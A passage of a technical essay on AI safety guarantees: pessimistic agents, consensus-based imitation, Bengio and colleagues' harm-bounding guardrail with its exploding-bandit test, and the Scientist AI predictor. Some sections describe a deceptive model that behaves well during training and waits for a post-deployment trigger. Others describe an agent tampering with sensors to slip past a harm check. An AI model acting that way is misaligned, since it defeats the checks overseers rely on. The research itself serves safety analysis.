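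Cohen and Hutter assume that the agent gives positive prior weight to the true environment and to the mentor's true policy, and that the real rewards stay above some positive number. They prove that the agent's policy then does at least as well as the mentor's in the long run, and that the probability of asking the mentor tends to zero.

The safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before, such as a chemical plant releasing its gas. The designers don't have to define the event or even think of it. The proof uses a "twin" of the true environment, which assigns every percept the same probability as the true environment does until the event happens, then gives a reward of zero forever. Data from before the event can't distinguish the two, so the twin's posterior remains a fixed multiple of the truth's. Since the truth probably never loses most of its probability, the twin probably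 won't lose most of its own before the event.

If the twin's posterior stays above 1 − β, the agent's group must include it, because the hypotheses outside the group hold less than 1 − β in total. Any policy that would cause the event at once then has a worst case of zero, so the agent picks another policy or asks the mentor. By Ville's inequality,

probability that the agent ever causes the event for the first time ≤ (1 − β) ÷ prior weight of the twin

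If the twin has a prior weight of one in a million and the designers will accept a 1 per cent risk, 1 − β can be at most one in a hundred million. The twin resembles the punishing environment in Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, which made AIXI follow an arbitrary policy. Here the same kind of threat keeps an agent away from one event.

The twin has to be on the agent's list, so some program must be able to recognize the event within the computing limits that define the list. If the prior favours short programs, an event that takes longer to describe has a twin with a lower weight, and the agent must be more pessimistic to avoid that event. The theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones. An agent pessimistic enough to avoid causing the first gas leak may also avoid producing the first cure for a disease, if both events are about equally easy to describe.

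However, the agent doesn't always copy its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between "heads", which gives a reward of 1, and "tails", which gives 1/2. However high β is, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half of the time. An observer testing whether the choices come from a fair coin will eventually become 99 per cent certain that they don't, which would be unlikely if the mentor made every choice. The safety theorem allows this because the mentor may make the choice that convinces the observer. The guarantee is therefore strong for events that the mentor would never cause, but weaker for events that the mentor would cause only rarely.

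### Imitation by consensus

An agent that imitates a person should also keep events rare if they are rare when the person acts. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022; first circulated in 2021) replaces hypotheses about the environment with hypotheses about a demonstrator, the person whose behaviour the system copies. Its method works without restarts, whereas earlier theory mostly covered tasks that restart after a failure, as when a driving program gets a new car after each crash.

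The imitator ranks its hypotheses by posterior and keeps each one that satisfies

its posterior ≥ A × (its posterior + the posteriors of all hypotheses ranked above it)

where A is a small fraction that the designers choose. For each action, the imitator finds the lowest probability that any kept hypothesis gives it, and takes the action with that probability. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than one. With the probability left over, the imitator asks the demonstrator to act, and it learns from what the demonstrator does.

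In one example, a travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. Each recommendation specifies four features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star, and for each client the agent requests each feature with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1. This gives 3^12, or 531,441, hypotheses. After 1,000 time steps in one run, the kept hypotheses assigned probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44 to one combination of features for the second client. The true probability was 0.22. The imitator therefore chose that combination on its own with probability 0.11, the lowest of these values, and settled the remaining probability by asking the agent.

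A client quits if the recommendations become clearly inconsistent with what they want. No client quit in 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, with A set to 10^(−14). The imitator asked for help about 487 times per run, or for roughly 4 per cent of the recommendations.

The true hypothesis stays in the kept set at all times with probability at least 1 − A ÷ w, where w is its prior weight. The sum in the rule never exceeds 1, so the imitator keeps any hypothesis whose posterior is at least A. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the true hypothesis's posterior ever falls below A is at most A ÷ w. While the true hypothesis is in the set, the imitator is never more likely to take a given action on its own than the demonstrator would be to take it.

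Cohen and colleagues also prove that requests for help become rare. The expected sum of the cubes of the imitator's probabilities of asking, over the whole future, is at most

number of actions × (24 ÷ w + 12) ÷ A³

In the restaurant example, the limit is about 2 × 10^50 if all the hypotheses start with equal weight. The sum is therefore finite, as the theorem requires, but the limit is too large to help predict how often a real imitator would ask.

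Another theorem shows that events that are very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge remain unlikely with the imitator in charge, as long as the environment responds to an action the same way whoever chose it. The theorem's upper limit on the imitator's probability of causing such an event is just as loose. In the restaurant example, the limit falls below 1 only if the demonstrator's probability of causing the event is less than one in a number with more than 10^16 digits. The simulations are much more encouraging than the theorems, but they cover only a small problem in which the list certainly contains the true hypothesis.

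The designers also have to choose A without knowing w. Cohen and colleagues suggest setting A a few orders of magnitude below w, but say they have no general advice on estimating w. They note that letting the demonstrator act for an initial period would often raise the posterior on the truth, and that this posterior can then serve as a much larger prior weight. This works well if many rivals disagree with the truth early on, but helps little if each rival disagrees only once, at a different time from the others.

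### From consensus to a bound on harm

Bengio and colleagues use the same rule to check any AI system's actions before it takes them. Each hypothesis about the world gives a probability that the proposed action will cause harm, and this probability may depend on everything observed so far. The check uses the rule with fraction A to select which hypotheses to keep, takes the highest probability of harm among them, and rejects the action if that probability exceeds a threshold.

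The bound follows in two steps. Let d be the risk of failure that the designers will accept. If A is below d × w, then with probability at least 1 − d, the true hypothesis is in the kept set at every moment. While it is there, the highest forecast in the set is at least as high as the true hypothesis's own, so

true probability of harm ≤ highest forecast of harm among the kept hypotheses

With probability at least 1 − d, this holds for every possible action at every time. If the true hypothesis has a prior weight of one in a million and d is 0.01, A must be below one in a hundred million.

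The following example shows how the choice of A affects the result.

| Rank of hypothesis | Posterior | Posterior ÷ total down to this rank | Forecast of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.090 | 0.091 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 |

If A is 0.05, the check keeps the top two hypotheses, and the highest forecast is 0.02. If A is 0.005, it also keeps the third, and the highest forecast is 0.6. The mixture's forecast, which averages over all four hypotheses, is 0.008. With a threshold of 0.05, the check would reject the action if A is 0.005 but allow it if A is 0.05. A check that used the mixture's forecast would also allow it.

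Bengio and colleagues also prove a weaker bound that doesn't require a kept set. This bound is the largest product of any hypothesis's posterior and its forecast of harm, divided by d × w. It is often useless because it can easily reach 1, a limit that every probability satisfies. With the values of w and d above, a single hypothesis with a posterior of one in a million and a harm forecast of 1 per cent would be enough to raise it to 1.

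If the observations are independent and identically distributed, the division becomes unnecessary after enough data. The true hypothesis then has the highest posterior, so any rival with a larger product must forecast more harm than the true hypothesis does. But the theorem doesn't give the amount of data needed, and the observations aren't independent and identically distributed when an agent changes its behaviour as it learns.

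Even when the bound holds, it limits the risk of each action separately. If the threshold is 10 per cent and the system takes 25 actions that each carry this risk, it has about a 93 per cent chance of causing harm at least once.

### Why the check is overcautious

Lowering A makes the rule more likely to keep the true hypothesis, but it can also keep many more false ones. If A is one in a hundred million, any hypothesis with at least that much posterior probability can block an action. The set of kept hypotheses is always finite, but it can be large. If the top hypothesis has a posterior of one half, the rule could keep as many as 50 million others, each with a posterior of one in a hundred million. The system would then need to find the highest forecast among all of them before every action.

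More data will remove most of these hypotheses if they make wrong predictions about what the system observes. The hypotheses that remain a problem agree with the truth about everything except an action that nobody has tried. Suppose a rival has the same prior weight as the truth and makes the same predictions, except that it predicts a disaster the first time the system opens a certain valve. Until someone opens the valve, the two posteriors are equal. The rival therefore stays in the kept set whenever the truth does, and the check stops the system from opening the valve, which would show that the rival is wrong.

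The agent in the earlier trap example also never tried the action that would have corrected its belief. Here the designers chose that outcome because they would rather lose a useful action than risk a fatal one. If the valve is safe, the system loses the valve's benefits forever, however much other data it collects.

Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems and suggest a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour, as in Cohen and Hutter's design. If the mentor opens the valve and nothing happens, the rival hypothesis loses its probability. The mentor must have some way of knowing that the valve is safe, and the method helps only with actions the mentor is willing to demonstrate.

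### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested several versions of the check in a simulated game. In each episode an agent has ten arms, each with a known list of ten 0s and 1s. There is also one hidden list of the same length. An arm's average reward is the number of positions at which its list and the hidden list both have a 1, and the actual reward is that average plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. There are 2^10, or 1,024, possible hidden lists, and the agent starts by giving each the same probability. It chooses arms at random but favours those with higher expected rewards.

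If a single reward exceeds a fixed limit, the game explodes and the episode ends. The limit is about 4.1, the average reward that the best arm would have in a typical episode. An arm with an average reward of 2 causes an explosion about 2 per cent of the time, one with an average of 3 about 14 per cent, and one with an average of 4 about 46 per cent. The game is designed so that reward conflicts with safety, as a company's profits can conflict with the public's interests. An episode lasts at most 25 steps and also ends early if the check rejects every arm.

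Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes for each version of the check, which they call a guardrail, at several thresholds.

| Guardrail | Forecast of harm that it compares with the threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | The true hypothesis's forecast | Almost no explosions at low thresholds, many at 0.1 |
| Average | The mixture's forecast | No explosions at low thresholds; many at higher ones, generally with less reward than the cheating guardrail |
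| Kept set | The highest forecast among the hypotheses kept with fraction A | Few explosions and little reward when A is near 0; frequent explosions when A is near 1 |
| Largest product | The forecast of the hypothesis with the largest product of posterior and harm forecast | About as cautious as the kept set with a low A |

The cheating guardrail, which no real system could use, shows how much of the risk comes from the threshold. At a threshold of 0.1, it allows arms with an average reward of 2, and pulling such an arm 25 times has about a 36 per cent chance of causing an explosion.

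With A close to 0, the kept-set guardrail rejected almost every action, even at the higher thresholds. Raising A let the agent take more risks and earn more, but at a threshold of 0.1 and a high A, explosions ended so many episodes early that the reward began to fall. At intermediate values of A, the guardrail performed much like the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse on both deaths and reward.

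Each hidden list has a prior weight of 1/1,024, so the theorem guarantees a 95 per cent chance of keeping the truth only when A is below about 0.00005. At values that low, the agent can do very little. At the intermediate settings the theorem guarantees nothing, and the experiment showed no clear advantage over using the average.

Another test used an agent that chose arms at random and continued without explosions. It measured how often the highest forecast in the kept set was at least the true probability of harm. For larger values of A, this happened much more often than the theorem guarantees. But when the true probability of harm was one half, a guardrail with a large A usually underestimated it. Most of its successes came from less dangerous actions, so a high overall success rate can hide failures on the most dangerous ones.

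The experiment is an early test under favourable conditions. The true hypothesis was certain to be on the list, and a computer could calculate the exact posterior over all 1,024 possibilities. For larger problems, Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to estimate the posterior and to search for cautious hypotheses. They warn that the networks would make errors, and that an agent might learn to propose actions whose danger the estimator misses. Several of the same researchers later considered how to train such an estimator, in work discussed below.

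### Recorded harm and actual harm

A system learns about harm from records, such as sensor readings, accident reports or people's ratings. Bengio and colleagues consider two hypotheses that differ only in how they treat these records. The "actual harm" hypothesis predicts that the record will show harm whenever harm has occurred. The "recorded harm" hypothesis predicts whatever the recording process will show. As long as the process works, the two hypotheses give every observation the same probability, so the ratio of their posteriors stays equal to the ratio of their priors, however many records accumulate.

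If the recording process fails, the data favour the hypothesis that is wrong for safety purposes. Suppose the two hypotheses start with even odds, and a broken sensor reports no harm during a real accident. If that reading has a probability of 0.01 under "actual harm" and 0.99 under "recorded harm", the odds become 99 to 1 in favour of "recorded harm". A few more such readings would make the probability of "actual harm" negligible.

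The retention theorem doesn't prevent this, because it applies to the hypothesis whose probabilities match those of the observations. Here the observations are the records, so once recording fails, that hypothesis is "recorded harm". "Actual harm" is then a false hypothesis about the data, even if a designer regards it as the true description of the world.

This matters because an agent that wants to do something the check forbids may be able to cause the failure by tampering with the sensor so that the record shows no harm. However, "actual harm" still has its share of the probability before the first failure, so if A is low enough, the kept set will very probably contain both hypotheses until then. If "actual harm" also counts tampering as a harm, its forecast will block the first attempt to tamper.

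Blocking each first attempt at tampering is enough in principle, because a second attempt then never happens. But this works only if some hypothesis classes tampering as harmful, and only for failures that the check can predict. If a sensor breaks by accident, the "actual harm" hypothesis can lose its probability, and the check may then allow tampering later.

### A deceptive hypothesis with a larger prior weight

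In a 2021 internet forum discussion of the imitation paper, one researcher questioned whether a grain of truth helps against deception. The researcher was worried about a model that behaves well during training because it has worked out that this serves some other goal, and then misbehaves later. This model would make the same predictions as an honest one on the training data. If it started with a larger prior weight, it would remain more probable than the honest model for as long as it kept behaving well.

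A deceptive model might start with more weight than an honest one because its goal can be simpler. Suppose both models consist of the same planning procedure plus a description of a goal. The honest model has to contain the complicated goal that its designers intended, while the deceptive model can have almost any simple goal, because planning for that goal will lead it to behave well during testing. If the deceptive model's description is 20 bits shorter, a prior based on program length gives it about a million times as much weight as the honest model.

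This objection is serious for a system that adopts the single most probable hypothesis, because the true hypothesis may keep its millionth of the probability forever and never affect what the system does. Critics on the forum argued that ordinary deep learning is similar, because training adjusts one network until it fits the data and doesn't keep a ranked list of alternatives.

The imitation paper's method avoids the problem by acting only when the hypotheses it keeps agree. Suppose the deceptive hypothesis holds nearly all of the posterior, the true hypothesis holds one millionth, and A is one in a hundred million. The imitator keeps both. It takes an action on its own only with the lowest probability that any kept hypothesis gives that action. When the deceptive hypothesis first predicts a harmful action that the demonstrator would never take, the true hypothesis gives that action a probability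 of zero, so the imitator won't take it. If the imitator asks the demonstrator instead, the demonstrator does something else, and the deceptive hypothesis loses much or all of its weight. The researcher who had raised the objection agreed that this was an advantage of the method, but doubted that anyone could reproduce it with neural networks.

One suggestion was to train many networks from different random starting points and treat them as the most probable hypotheses. The objection was that networks trained in the same way tend to behave alike, so they might all make the same error. The objection seems strong because consensus protects the imitator only if at least one network is right when the others are wrong. The theorem ensures that at least one hypothesis is right by including the true one.

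Another suggestion was to train a single predictor on artificial environments drawn from a broad prior, and reward it for declining to answer when it cannot be confident. If the real environment were also a draw from that prior, a deceptive predictor could not tell when training had ended, so it could not wait until deployment to misbehave. The sceptical side replied that any competitive system would need to learn from text about the real world, which would reveal such things as the year. A deceptive predictor might then wait for a sign that appears only after training, such as news that someone has factored a particular large number. The two sides eventually found that much of their disagreement was about the realizability assumption. If the real world isn't like a draw from the training prior, good behaviour on the artificial environments doesn't guarantee good behaviour after deployment.

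### An honest predictor instead of a list

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design called Scientist AI for training a network safely. The network learns to estimate the posterior probability of statements in ordinary language, mathematics or computer code. A separate program uses these estimates to withhold any answer whose release would raise the predicted odds of a specified harm by too much.

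The design has two main safeguards against a network that pursues goals of its own. Before training, a process labels each data item as either a fact, such as a direct measurement or a proven theorem, or a claim that someone made. "The earth is flat" would appear only as a statement by a named source at a certain time. The network is trained to explain why people make such claims, so it is less likely to imitate them. The training must also be "consequence-invariant", meaning nobody may reward, rank or select networks according to what happens in the world after they make predictions. A network can still learn to predict the effects of its own answers, but training does not favour networks whose answers have particular effects.

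The labels partly address the problem of recorded harm. If the data contain "the plant manager reported no leak", the network can give "there was no leak" a separate probability. This works only if the network uses the second sentence to refer to real leaks and not to what someone would report. Bengio and colleagues assume that it will learn to do so from the structure of language and the factual data it does have, but they say that experiments need to confirm this. They also acknowledge that a network might contain beliefs it never expresses in statements.

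### What the 2026 theorem proves

The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous network. A network counts as dangerous if releasing its answers, even with the check in place, would raise the odds of the specified harm by more than a set amount. To state the bound, Bengio and colleagues sort all possible networks into bands according to how well they score on the training objective. Let R be the largest fraction of dangerous networks in any band before training, when the networks are random. Let C be the largest factor by which training could increase that fraction within a band. Then, at every stage of training,

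probability of a dangerous network ≤ C × R

If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion. The inequality is simple given the definitions, but it is hard to know how large C and R are. The paper offers arguments about their sizes rather than measurements.

The case for a small R is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Suppose a harmful plan succeeds only if the network wrongly judges it safe at 40 separate checks, and a random network has an independent one-in-ten chance of making each error. It would make all 40 with probability 10^(−40). Bengio and colleagues don't apply this argument to disasters that a single mistake could cause.

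The argument for a small C is that consequence-invariant training does not select for dangerous networks. It could increase their share only if some feature that helps a network score well also happened to make it dangerous.

The claim that these accidents remain small seems to be the most doubtful step. Forty independent errors are extremely improbable, but one mechanism inside a network could produce all of them, just as the simple goal in the forum argument produced a long series of coordinated actions. Random networks almost never contain such a mechanism, so R could still be tiny. But training builds complicated mechanisms because they improve predictions, and C would be large if some of these also planned towards a goal. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a network would still have to make a recognizable pattern of errors, which would make it less accurate, and that training never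 rewards the pattern. This is a reason to think the danger is less likely, but it doesn't give a value for C, which is needed to calculate the bound for a real network.

The paper specifies what the labelling process must achieve but does not give a finished algorithm for it. The design also calls for a network trained from the start on labelled data, not one built from an existing language model. Bengio and colleagues suggest that adapting an existing model to their training method could still provide evidence about whether the method improves safety and accuracy.

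### Safe according to the posterior

The 2026 theorem also measures harm differently from the 2024 bound. The 2024 bound limits the probability of harm in the true world, provided that the truth is on the list and A is low enough. The 2026 theorem measures harm by the posterior given the training data. A network that matches this posterior exactly is honest by definition, and it is also safe by definition if the posterior predicts an acceptable level of harm with the check in place.

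The posterior can be wrong about danger. If no training data suggest that a new solvent is poisonous, the posterior may assign a very low probability to its being poisonous. An honest network will output this probability, the check will release the recipe, and people may be poisoned even though the theorem's conclusion holds. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether the data contain enough information to recognize such hazards. They also exclude misuse, attacks through malicious questions, and the safety of agents that other people build on top of the predictor.

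The paper assumes a grain of truth, meaning that at least one of the causal models that language, mathematics and code can express is correct. This assumption supports its argument that the predictor will be accurate, but the safety bound doesn't use it. A grain of truth also wouldn't be enough to make the check reliable, because the network estimates an average over hypotheses rather than the worst forecast among them. Suppose the true hypothesis holds 0.1 per cent of the posterior and predicts that releasing an answer will certainly cause harm, while all the others predict none. A network that estimated the average exactly would put the probability of harm at 0.001. A check that rejects only risks above 1 per cent would release the answer, whereas the 2024 check would block it for any A up to 0.001.
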